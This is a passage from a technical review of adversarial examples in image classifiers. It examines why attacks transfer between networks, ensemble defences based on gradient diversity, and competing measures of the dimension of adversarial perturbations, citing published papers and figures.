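Both models remained easy to fool, but neither model's attack worked on the other. The usual gradient step still fooled the linear model, while a sign change in the centre fooled the quadratic one. (The paper describes flipping both central pixels, but that would leave their product unchanged, so the attack must flip only one.)

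The two adversarial sets still overlap, since making both changes at once fools both models. But the models are not similar enough for an attack on one to work on the other. The artificial pattern proves that transfer is not inevitable, though real datasets may not contain anything similar.

### Nearly perpendicular gradients on ImageNet

Large networks trained on photographs resemble each other much less than the MNIST results suggest. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared the gradients of three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet on 100 ImageNet photographs. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was only 0.01 to 0.04, an angle of 88 to 89 degrees. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence against Goodfellow's explanation of transfer, in which different models learn similar weights.

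Attacks still transferred to the other networks. A single gradient step with a root-mean-square size of about 23.5 gray levels reduced those networks' accuracy to between 7% and 25%, while random noise of the same size left their accuracy between 67% and 86%.

The cosines are small but well above chance. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, so the networks' gradients are roughly 4 to 15 times as aligned as random directions.

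The step is also so long that it needs very little alignment. *How Local Is Local Enough* used DeepFool to estimate the distance to the nearest boundary for four ImageNet classifiers, and found 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels. If the networks from 2016 were similar, the linear formula would require a cosine of only 0.003 to 0.006 for a step of 23.5 gray levels, which is less than the measured values. A perturbation of 1.25 gray levels would require a cosine of 0.05 to 0.10, which is more than any pair of networks had. When Liu and colleagues used an optimiser to find perturbations of about this size, the other networks indeed kept 84% to 100% accuracy.

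This calculation uses the linear approximation far beyond the distance over which it is accurate, so the good match may be partly luck. But it does show that adversarial examples can transfer often between models whose gradients are nearly perpendicular.

The boundaries of different models can also line up further from the image, where the local gradient is a poor guide to their location. Liu and colleagues mapped the predictions for one photograph in a plane containing VGG-16's gradient and a random perpendicular direction. The edges of the region with the correct label lined up well across all five networks. Inside this region, VGG-16 also had a small hole of wrong predictions that the other networks lacked, so an attack that ended there would not transfer.

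The networks agree less on the wrong label. When a step along VGG-16's gradient fooled two networks, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 35% of cases. That is far above chance with 1,000 classes, but well below the 84.6% that Goodfellow and colleagues found for a linear model and a deep network on MNIST.

An attacker can also look for the overlap directly by attacking several models together. The sum of four perpendicular gradients of equal length has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them. Liu and colleagues optimised perturbations against four networks at once and tested them on the fifth. Its accuracy fell to 6% or less, even though the perturbations were smaller than before, at about 17 gray levels.

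#### Changing the alignment

Networks with the same architecture have more similar gradients. In *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The average cosine between the two networks' gradients was 0.38 for VGG-11 and between 0.13 and 0.15 for two ResNet architectures.

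The researchers then trained a second network with a penalty for aligning its gradients with those of the first. For VGG-11, this reduced the cosine similarity between the gradients to 0.007 and lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 86.2%. Attacks computed on an ordinary VGG-11 transferred much less often to the new network. On ImageNet, increasing the penalty made the gradients less aligned and transfer rarer. These experiments are better evidence that alignment affects transfer than a correlation among existing models, because the researchers changed the alignment directly.

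The measurements conflict, and there is still no agreed description. *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026) still calls the gradients of high-performing classifiers "often highly consistent", but the ImageNet cosines support that only in the weak sense that they exceed chance.

### Directions shared across a dataset

GAAS finds a new set of directions for every input. *The data-driven transferable adversarial space* (Liu and Canu, 2025) instead learns one set of directions for a whole dataset. Each adversarial perturbation is a weighted combination of these directions, followed by a nonlinear projection, and a greedy algorithm chooses the directions. This approach is closer to the class-mean shift and to the universal perturbations that fool a model on many images.

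On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Liu and Canu found that the space they learned from one network also applied to others. The space learned from an ordinary network was a subset of the one learned from a robust network. The robust network can still be harder to fool, because the space doesn't measure how far an attack has to go along each direction. Liu and Canu conclude that the data distribution is the underlying cause of adversarial examples. Their results support this for the directions that transfer between networks, but the data distribution may not explain every attack on a single model.

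### Ensembles with dissimilar gradients

If similar gradients cause transfer, a group of models with dissimilar gradients might be hard to fool together. This is the reasoning behind the training penalty that Kariyappa and Qureshi used, called the gradient alignment loss:

log Σ exp(cos(g_a, g_b))

The sum runs over all pairs of models in the ensemble, and the exponential gives the most weight to the pair with the most similar gradients. The researchers also replaced ReLUs with leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope for negative inputs, because ordinary ReLUs set many gradient entries to zero, which makes the penalty hard to train.

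They attacked an ensemble of five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples from a separately trained ensemble. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, the penalty raised accuracy under the most successful attack from 8.6% to 50.0%. At a limit of 0.09, it raised accuracy only from 3.2% to 11.7%. The penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

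#### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

Even perpendicular gradients leave a direction between them that raises both losses. *TRS* (2021) proves an upper limit on how often attacks transfer, which gets weaker as this quantity grows:

εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) + βε²

Here B is the maximum length of the gradients, S is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients, and β limits how quickly each gradient can change. The square root is the cosine between either gradient and the direction halfway between them when the cosine between the gradients is S. Changing the gradients from parallel to perpendicular reduces the first term by only 15%, from 2εB to 1.71εB, whereas halving B would halve it.

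The limit on β matters because gradients that are perpendicular at an image may not be perpendicular nearby. Two zigzagging boundaries can run very close together even though their segments meet at right angles almost everywhere. The method in *TRS* therefore also penalizes large gradients throughout a neighbourhood of each training image.

The researchers compared several ensembles on CIFAR-10, including one trained only for perpendicular gradients and one from *DVERGE* (2020), which trains its members to have different weaknesses without directly comparing their gradients. The attacker had access to the weights:

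| Ensemble | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 0.02 | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kariyappa and Qureshi | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Perpendicular gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *DVERGE* | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| *TRS* | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients kept more than half of its accuracy under a single large step, but none under many small steps with half the budget. This is the usual sign of gradient masking. The penalty on gradient length probably explains much of *TRS*'s advantage, since it makes each member harder to fool even if the members don't differ.

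#### Attacks designed for ensembles

The remaining robustness mostly disappeared under a better attack. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) pointed out in *MORA* that diverse gradients partly cancel when an attacker adds them up, so ordinary attacks receive a weak or misleading signal. Their attack reweights each member at every step according to how easily it can be used to fool the ensemble. Under it, most of the ensemble defences they tested had robust accuracy at or near 0% on CIFAR-10 for budgets up to 0.02.

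They also found that an attacker does not have to fool most of the members. Suppose an ensemble adds up its members' scores. Three members favour the right class by 1 point each, and two favour a wrong class by 2 points each. The wrong class wins by 4 points to 3, although most members are correct. An ensemble may therefore still not be robust even if few directions fool every member.

The same cancellation may account for part of the drop in direction counts that Kariyappa and Qureshi reported for their ensemble.

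### Detectors that use separate frequencies

Models that use different parts of the input have perpendicular gradients by construction. Hooda and colleagues applied this to detecting images made by generative models, which leave traces across many spatial frequencies. A classifier can detect these images well from about 6% of the frequencies. Their detector, D4, ranks the frequencies by how useful they are to an attacker and assigns them in turn to four networks, so that no network gets all the vulnerable ones.

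To extend Lemma 1 to n such models, they count perpendicular perturbations that raise every model's loss by the required amount γ_j. If a perturbation r does this, its dot product with the sum of the gradients is at least the sum of the γ_j. The gradients are perpendicular, so the squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared lengths, and the argument from Lemma 1 gives

k ≤ ε²(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_n‖²) / (γ₁ + … + γ_n)²

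If all n models have the same gradient length and γ, this is 1/n of the count for one model. For example, four models with 16 directions each would share four directions.

For mismatched models the formula is only an upper limit, although Hooda and colleagues state it as an exact count. Suppose ε is 1, one model has a gradient of length 10 and needs a gain of 1 to be fooled, and another has a gradient of length 1 and needs a gain of 2. No perturbation within this limit can fool the second model, yet the formula gives 11 shared directions.

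The corresponding lemma for the ℓ∞ norm gives a reduction by n², but it fails in a simple case. If two models have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) and each needs a gain of 1, the perturbation (1, 1) fools both with a budget of 1, although the formula gives zero. An ℓ∞ budget allows every input value to change by the full amount, so when the models use separate values, fooling one leaves the full budget for fooling the other. This may not hold if the budget applies to pixels while the models use frequencies, because each frequency involves many pixels.

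The experiments limited perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 10, and attackers could only query the detector, up to 50,000 times per image. The most successful of six attacks fooled D4 on 28% of images, compared with 93% for a single adversarially trained network that used all the frequencies. Average precision for detection on unaltered images fell from 98% to 93%. The results do not cover attackers with access to the weights. The approach also needs a task in which small parts of the input are each enough to determine the answer, and Hooda and colleagues knew of no suitable way to divide CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images.

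### Gradient diversity in recent work

Researchers still use gradient diversity as a defence. *DRIFT* (2025) trains several filters that alter an image before classification, and encourages their gradients to diverge. In both convolutional networks and transformers, adversarial examples computed through one filter with 40 PGD steps rarely worked through another. This supports the link between gradient alignment and transfer. However, an attacker who knows all the filters could target them together, as Yu and colleagues did with earlier ensembles.

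*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reviews ensemble robustness and includes the argument that the models' gradients must change slowly as well as be misaligned. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) finds that diversity also helps attackers, because adversarial examples transfer better when computed on a more varied set of models. Its attack uses different models at different steps to limit computation.

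## Other ways to measure the dimension, and why the numbers differ

Published figures for the dimension of a network's adversarial examples include 7 and 44 for MNIST and more than 130,000 for ImageNet. Most of these figures are compatible because they measure different things.

In the ordinary mathematical sense, the region of misclassified inputs almost always has as many dimensions as the input. If the network misclassifies x + r by some margin, it also misclassifies every point close enough to x + r, and those points form a small ball that extends in all d directions. For an MNIST digit, the region therefore has 784 dimensions as long as one attack succeeds, however robust the network is, so any smaller count must use a different definition of dimension.

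The misclassified region has as many dimensions as the input even when the network ignores most directions. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that a linear layer with more inputs than outputs cannot respond to every change. If a network's first layer has 784 inputs and 100 outputs, changes of any size along at least 684 dimensions leave the output unchanged. In tests on CIFAR-10, the largest of these harmless changes altered the output by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error, while random noise of the same size altered it by 5.0. Adding a harmless change to an adversarial perturbation leaves it adversarial, so the misclassified region extends along the harmless directions too. In the 784-input example, the region therefore has 784 dimensions, though only 100 influence the label.

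### Attacks confined to a random subspace

One alternative is to ask how much of the input an attacker needs to control. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker a random m-dimensional subspace for each image, spanned by either m randomly chosen pixel values or m random perpendicular directions. They ran PGD with every step confined to that subspace. They attacked small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

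The attacks succeeded less often as m shrank, but the drop was large only when m fell below about 10% of d. (The researchers also counted images that the network misclassified without any attack. The ResNet50 had an accuracy of about 73%, so its rate starts at roughly 27%.)

They also found that a larger budget makes up for a smaller subspace in a predictable way. Success depended almost entirely on the single quantity

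ε(m/d)^(1/q)

where q is 1 for an ℓ∞ budget and 2 for an ℓ2 budget. An attacker who controls 1% of the pixel values therefore needs 100 times the usual change per pixel, or 10 times the usual Euclidean length. The norms differ because an ℓ∞ budget gives each pixel its own allowance, which the attacker loses along with the pixel. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker can spend the whole length on the pixels that remain. The rule partly breaks down for the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of the absolute changes.

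A linear classifier follows the same rule. Its largest ℓ∞ gain is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights on the inputs the attacker can change, and a random 1% of the weights has about 1% of the total. Its largest ℓ2 gain is proportional to the Euclidean length of those weights. A random 1% has about 1% of the squared length, and so about 10% of the length.

Godfrey and colleagues conclude that their results support the linearity explanation, but the support is limited because a curved loss might also follow the rule fairly well. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, and a random subspace contains about the same share of each new gradient.

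*Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) develops the theory to explain why attackers who can only query a model need so few queries. One such attack changes as few as 1,665 random values of an ImageNet photograph, about 1% of the total, and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, with inputs made of d independent, standard normal values. If d is 10,000, a typical input has length about 100. An attacker can change an input by a distance of up to 10, but only within a random 100-dimensional subspace. The projection of the weight vector onto that subspace has about √(100/10,000), or 10%, of the vector's full length, so the attacker can move an input by about 1 towards the boundary. About 68% of inputs lie within that distance, so an attacker who controls 1%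 of the dimensions can flip most labels by changing each input by about a tenth of its length.

For nonlinear models, Dohmatob and colleagues replace the distance to the boundary with the pointwise margin, and the weight vector with the gradient. If the gradient barely changes during the attack, nearly the same bound on the success rate holds. If it changes at a limited rate, a weaker bound holds, which counts only half of the attacker's step. The theorems cover two-class classifiers, including networks with random hidden layers and two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. They do not cover fully trained networks in general, but the bounds held in an experiment with a convolutional network trained to distinguish 0s from 8s.

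#### How this relates to the direction count

Under the linear approximation, the number of dimensions an attacker needs is inversely related to the GAAS count. A random subspace of m dimensions contains about √(m/d) of the gradient's length. An attack inside it succeeds if ε√(m/d) is at least the boundary distance ρ, so the attacker needs

m ≈ d(ρ/ε)²

A random subspace typically contains an adversarial perturbation if its dimension is at least d/(ε/ρ)², where d is the input dimension and (ε/ρ)² is the predicted direction count before rounding. For an MNIST digit with 16 directions, 784/16 = 49 dimensions are typically enough.

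The two numbers describe the same geometry. If the 784-dimensional space is divided at random into 16 perpendicular subspaces of 49 dimensions each, the gradient's projection onto each subspace is about a quarter as long as the gradient itself. The best step within each subspace therefore has a cosine of about 1/4 with the gradient. These 16 steps are perpendicular to each other and all succeed or come close, so they form a GAAS set. A more fragile network therefore has a higher direction count, and an attacker needs fewer dimensions to fool it.

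### Directions shared by many inputs

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) that such changes exist for standard image classifiers. Their conference poster, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), reports fooling rates between 78% and 94%.

To explain this, they looked for directions that many images share. For each image they found the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, which meets the boundary at a right angle, and scaled it to length 1. They made these vectors the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which show how much of the collection lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The singular values fell quickly, unlike those of random vectors, which fall slowly, so a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions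 contains most of the perturbation vectors.

The size of this subspace depends on the cutoff chosen for the singular values, which shrink gradually and do not drop to zero. It can also depend on how the network was trained. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), the singular values of FGSM perturbations again fell quickly, but more slowly for an adversarially trained MNIST network.

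A classifier can have a small shared subspace and a high direction count. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its shared subspace has one dimension, even if GAAS finds 44 perpendicular perturbations at one input. Conversely, a network could have only one successful direction at each image, but a different one for each image. The shared subspace would then grow with the number of images, while the count stayed at 1.

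The boundary's curvature may also matter. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) models the boundary in two ways. In the flat model, universal perturbations exist because the perpendiculars to the boundary nearly fit into a low-dimensional space; in the curved model, they exist because the boundary bends towards many images along the same directions. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), another version of the same work, reports measurements that fit the curved model. On networks for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, universal perturbations lay along strongly curved directions, although the algorithm used to find them did not take curvature into account.

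#### One perturbation, many chosen labels

Different images also have their own attack directions. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, chose a target label for each image in a batch and looked for one perturbation that, when added to every image, would make the network assign each its target label. On a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, this worked for batches of up to about 160 images, with perturbations well above the common budget of 8/255.

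Fort used this to estimate the number of separate class regions around an image. If a random perturbation gives each image its chosen label with probability 1/1,000, it does so for all n images with probability 1/1,000ⁿ, so there must be about 1,000ⁿ regions. For around 100 images, that number has hundreds of digits.

This counts regions rather than dimensions, and the linear approximation offers a simpler explanation that doesn't require a vast number of regions. If the 160 images have perpendicular gradients of equal length towards their target labels, the sum of those gradients has a cosine of 1/√160, or about 0.08, with each gradient. A long enough step along the sum would therefore move all 160 images towards their targets.

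### The rank of a perturbation

Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank. They support this with a theorem and an experiment, but "rank" means something different in each.

The theorem concerns the gradient at one point. A classifier with C classes has C scores, each with its own gradient. The gradient of any loss that depends only on those scores is a weighted sum of the C gradients, so it lies in a space of at most C dimensions. This limit is 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

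The bound applies to a single gradient. An attack with many steps can leave the space spanned by the original C gradients, because the gradients change as the image changes. Even one sign step generally leaves this space, because replacing every entry of a vector with its sign generally gives a vector that is not a weighted sum of those gradients. GAAS can also find more than C directions, because most of each GAAS perturbation is perpendicular to the gradient.

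Liu and colleagues treated each colour channel of an image as a matrix (224 by 224 for ImageNet) and measured how much an attack changed its singular values. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. They also rebuilt perturbations from only the largest 20% of their singular values. The rebuilt perturbations had a median ℓ2 length of 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the original attack. Dropping singular values can only shorten a perturbation, so the researchers presumably enlarged or adjusted the rebuilt versions until these fooled the network.

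The rank of a matrix describes the pattern within one perturbation, not how many perturbations fool the network. In a 224-by-224 image, a perturbation that brightens a few columns from top to bottom has rank 1, while one that brightens only the pixels on the diagonal has rank 224. Each is a single direction in the input space, and either could be the only one that fools the network.

The idea is still useful to attackers. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to compress gradients from a reference model, then restricted query-based attacks to the compressed space. This reduced the median perturbation one attack needed against a vision transformer on ImageNet from 1.63 to about 1.07. The reference model differed from the transformer in architecture and training data, so the result is good evidence that models partly share useful attack directions.

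### One direction per layer

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, obtain a much smaller number from the structure of a ReLU network. A Householder reflection reverses one direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Replacing a vector's entries with their absolute values has the same effect on that vector as one such reflection. A ReLU averages the original vector with this reflected one, so each ReLU layer has the same effect on its input as removing the part that lies along one direction.

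Suppose a ReLU layer receives (3, −4, −3) and outputs (3, 0, 0). Removing the input's component along the unit vector (0, 0.8, 0.6) gives the same result, so one direction accounts for both of the units that are off. This direction depends on the image. Each ReLU layer has one, and carrying it back through the earlier weight matrices gives a direction in the input space. A network with L linear layers has L − 1 ReLU layers between them, so these input directions span at most L − 1 dimensions.

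The researchers tested a convolutional network with three ReLU layers and two pooling layers on MNIST. They rewrote each pooling layer as two ReLU layers, which made seven ReLU layers and gave seven directions out of 784. With a perturbation budget of a tenth of each digit's length, or about 0.92, a strong set of attacks fooled the network on 28.01% of test digits. When the researchers removed the part of each perturbation in the span of the seven directions, the rate fell to 9.20%. Removing the part in a random seven-dimensional subspace instead reduced it only to 25.42%.

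These directions clearly matter to the attacks, but the result does not show that attacks need them. The researchers removed part of each finished perturbation and did not let the attacker search again without the seven directions. Many perturbations probably also crossed the boundary only narrowly, since removing a random seven-dimensional subspace stopped about 9% of the attacks, even though such a subspace contains less than 1% of a typical perturbation's squared length.

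The seven directions are also weak attacks by themselves. Steps of up to three times the budget along them fooled the network on 7.79% of digits, compared with 1.88% for random directions. Steps equal to the budget fooled it on only 0.64%.

One reason may be that the expansion matches the network's output at the image but not how that output changes nearby. In the example above, adding (0, 0.3, −0.4) to the layer's input leaves both negative units negative, so the ReLU output stays at (3, 0, 0). The fixed expansion, however, passes the added vector on unchanged, because that vector is perpendicular to (0, 0.8, 0.6). The limit of L − 1 therefore does not apply to the number of directions to which the network is sensitive.

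### Perceptual manifolds

The largest figures come from Salvatore and colleagues, who in March 2026 measured whole classes instead of the region around one image. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. For "cat", this includes pictures of cats, but also other objects and meaningless patterns that the network confidently classifies as cats.

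To sample from this set, they start with an image whose values are random between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", keeping the values in that range, and stop when the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times and estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways.

The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over different directions. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances along the samples' principal directions, it is

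(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If ten variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 10. If one variance is 9, nine are 1 and the rest are zero, the ratio is 3.6, because one direction accounts for half the total variance.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances from each sample to its closest and second-closest neighbours. When the dimension is high, the two distances are almost equal. The median ratio of the second to the first is 2 in one dimension, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. Reliable estimates of high dimensions require an enormous number of samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their figures for networks as lower bounds.

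| Set of images | Input values | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Real photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

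CLIP matches images to text, so the researchers used a threshold on the similarity between the two. A string of random letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom". A standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet had a participation ratio above 130,000.

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and real images "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They propose that it causes adversarial examples, because if the "cat" set fills almost all of the input space, every picture of a dog must be close to it.

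#### The ellipsoid argument

They make this precise with a simplified model, in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. Two random points differ by an average squared distance of 1/6 in each dimension. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the dimensions, so each of those contributes its full 1/6. The second term is the distance that remains within the other d dimensions.

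For CIFAR-10, the squared distance is about 500 (a length of about 22) when d is small. In simulations with radii between 6 and 30, it falls to about 50 (a length of about 7) when d is 3,072. The formula gives a squared distance of about 11 in that case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. The common budget of 8/255 allows a length of only about 1.74, so although high dimension brings a set closer in this model, that doesn't explain why such small attacks succeed.

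#### The test on 18 networks

The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and that these manifolds are further from any given image. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%. The squared distance from random noise to the manifold ranged from almost zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. Distances from real photographs were only slightly shorter. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

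Samples from most of the sets looked like noise. But in a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" were recognisable. Those sets had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, among the lowest in the study.

The correlation does not establish which property causes the other. None of these networks was trained to have low-dimensional perceptual manifolds. The robust ones had gone through adversarial training, which could make a network robust and shrink its manifolds as a side effect. A better test would reduce the dimension directly and then measure robustness.

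The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. A million images of pure noise, each with D values, have an expected participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/1,000,000), which is 3,063 for CIFAR-10. The standard network's figure is almost the same, at 3,060, because its samples barely moved from their starting points. Small changes were enough to make the network confident, so its estimate mostly describes the starting noise. If the search had started from plain images of a single random colour, which vary in only three ways, and moved them just as little, the same network would have a participation ratio near 3.

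The fixed threshold of 0.9 also affects networks differently. Standard networks often give real photographs a probability above 0.95, but robust networks typically give them only 0.6 to 0.7, so a robust network's perceptual manifold leaves out many real photographs that the network labels correctly.

The photographs and the perceptual manifolds are also different sets. A photograph of a cat with faint random noise still looks like a cat, so the set of all images that people would call cats also has full dimension. The figures of 10 to 20 are for photographs that somebody took, not for every image that people would recognise. Dimension also does not determine volume. Shrinking a set by 1% in each of 3,072 dimensions leaves both estimates unchanged but divides its volume by more than 20 trillion.

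Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem seems to be a counterexample to Salvatore and colleagues' conclusion that robustness requires a large reduction in dimension. Their robust classifier responds only to the brightness of the right half of the image. Slightly brightening a whole noise image is enough to move it into the "white" class, so samples produced this way would keep almost all their dimensions. The classifier's classes are therefore high-dimensional, yet it is robust on the images it was made for.

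A milder example is one of the 18 real networks, which had a robust accuracy of 43.21% even though the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. The study is good evidence that robustness is associated with lower-dimensional confident regions, particularly among the most robust networks, but it does not show that dimension explains adversarial examples.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

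In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), Ma, Li and colleagues used another measure, local intrinsic dimensionality, to tell adversarial examples from ordinary inputs. It describes how fast the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. If doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by 8, the local dimension is 3, because 2³ = 8. They computed it from the outputs of a network's hidden layers.

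Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how data points lie around an adversarial example after the network has processed them. It does not count the perturbations that would fool the network. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, also found it unreliable. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they varied how confidently the network misclassified the adversarial examples and tried examples computed on a different network. The measure was ineffective for these transferred examples, even though they also fool the network.

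### Which numbers can hold together

Several of these measures can give very different numbers for the same classifier without contradicting each other. For example, suppose a linear classifier has two classes and 784 input values, and an input's distance to the boundary is a quarter of the budget. The misclassified region has 784 dimensions, GAAS finds 16 perpendicular perturbations, an attacker needs a random subspace of about 49 dimensions, and the gradients at all inputs lie along one line. If the budget doubles, GAAS finds 64 perturbations and the attacker needs only about 12 dimensions, while the other two results stay the same.

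The seven Householder directions don't conflict with the 44 GAAS directions. The misclassified region has full dimension, so adversarial perturbations need not lie in the span of the seven Householder directions, which can contain at most seven perpendicular vectors. The two experiments also used different networks and very different perturbation budgets. Under the linear formula, an average of 44 directions at a length of 5 would shrink to about 1.5 at Johnson and Rim's budget of 0.92.

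| Measure | What it counts | One input or many | Does it depend on the budget? | Typical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the misclassified region | Directions in which a small ball of errors extends | One | No, once an attack succeeds with room to spare | d |
| GAAS | Perpendicular perturbations that fool the network | One | Yes, it grows roughly with ε² | 44 and 15 for two MNIST networks, at a length of 5 |
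| Random subspace | Dimensions the attacker has to control | Many, with a new subspace for each | Yes, it falls as ε grows | Success drops sharply below about 10% of d |
| Shared boundary perpendiculars | Directions that contain most of the shortest attacks | Many | No | Far below d, with no sharp cut-off |
| Gradients of the class scores | Directions that affect the scores, to first order | One | No | At most the number of classes |
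| Rank of a perturbation as an image | Row and column patterns within one perturbation | One | Not directly | The top 20% of singular values are nearly enough |
| Householder expansion | One direction for each ReLU layer | One | No | 7 of 784 |
| Perceptual manifold (participation ratio) | Spread of the images that a network confidently assigns to a class | Many samples | No, but it depends on the confidence threshold and the starting images | About 3,060 of 3,072 for a standard network, 250 for the most robust |
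| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Growth in the number of neighbours in a hidden layer | One, compared with many others | Only through the choice of attack | Varies with the layer and the attack |

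## Explanations that do not rest on linearity

The number of adversarial directions at an input measures how vulnerable a network is there, but does not explain why training left it vulnerable. Besides linearity, researchers have proposed boundary tilting and exponential misalignment as explanations, both covered earlier. Others attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data, to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, to a decision boundary that bends around the images, or to the way a network packs many features into few dimensions.

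### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that networks are fooled because they use real but fragile patterns in the data. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change to the image within the perturbation budget. Useful features that are not robustly useful are called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a network for using them.

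Suppose two values describe each input. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Either value alone identifies the class 97.7% of the time. A change of 0.2 is enough to move the second value's average from 0.1 to −0.1, but it moves the first's only from 1 to 0.8.

If the two values vary independently and follow normal distributions, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 40. Using both values cuts the error rate from 2.3% to 0.2%, but it also reduces the distance from a typical input to the boundary from 1 to 0.2. Under the linear formula, the direction count would therefore rise about 25-fold, given enough input dimensions.

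This classifier and the one in Ilyas and colleagues' theoretical model, where each class follows a normal distribution, are both exactly linear. The boundary in Ilyas and colleagues' model is also tilted, but the tilt reduces errors on new inputs, whereas Tanay and Griffin attributed tilting to overfitting.

#### Training on relabelled adversarial images

Their best-known experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain anything useful for classifying ordinary images. The researchers used PGD to perturb each CIFAR-10 training photograph, by an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, until a standard network assigned it a chosen wrong class. They then labelled the photograph with that class, so a picture that people still see as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

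In one version, the wrong class was chosen at random, so the visible content had almost no relation to the label. In the other, every image of a class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
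| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% in the last row is the more surprising result, because a network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible shape would have learned the wrong label for them. The network must therefore have relied heavily on patterns in the perturbations.

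In a second experiment, which went in the opposite direction, the researchers built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on it in the ordinary way. The new network labelled 85.4% of ordinary test images correctly, and 21.85% under an attack of length 0.5. Under the same attack, a network trained normally on the original images labelled 0% correctly, and the adversarially trained network labelled 70.9% correctly. Changing only the data therefore produced some robustness, though less than a third of what adversarial training did.

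Non-robust features also explain transfer. If a pattern in the data predicts the label, networks trained separately will tend to find it, and a perturbation that reverses the pattern will fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. Ordinary transfer attacks most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. The researchers suggest that the overlapping directions Tramèr and colleagues found correspond to non-robust features that the models share.

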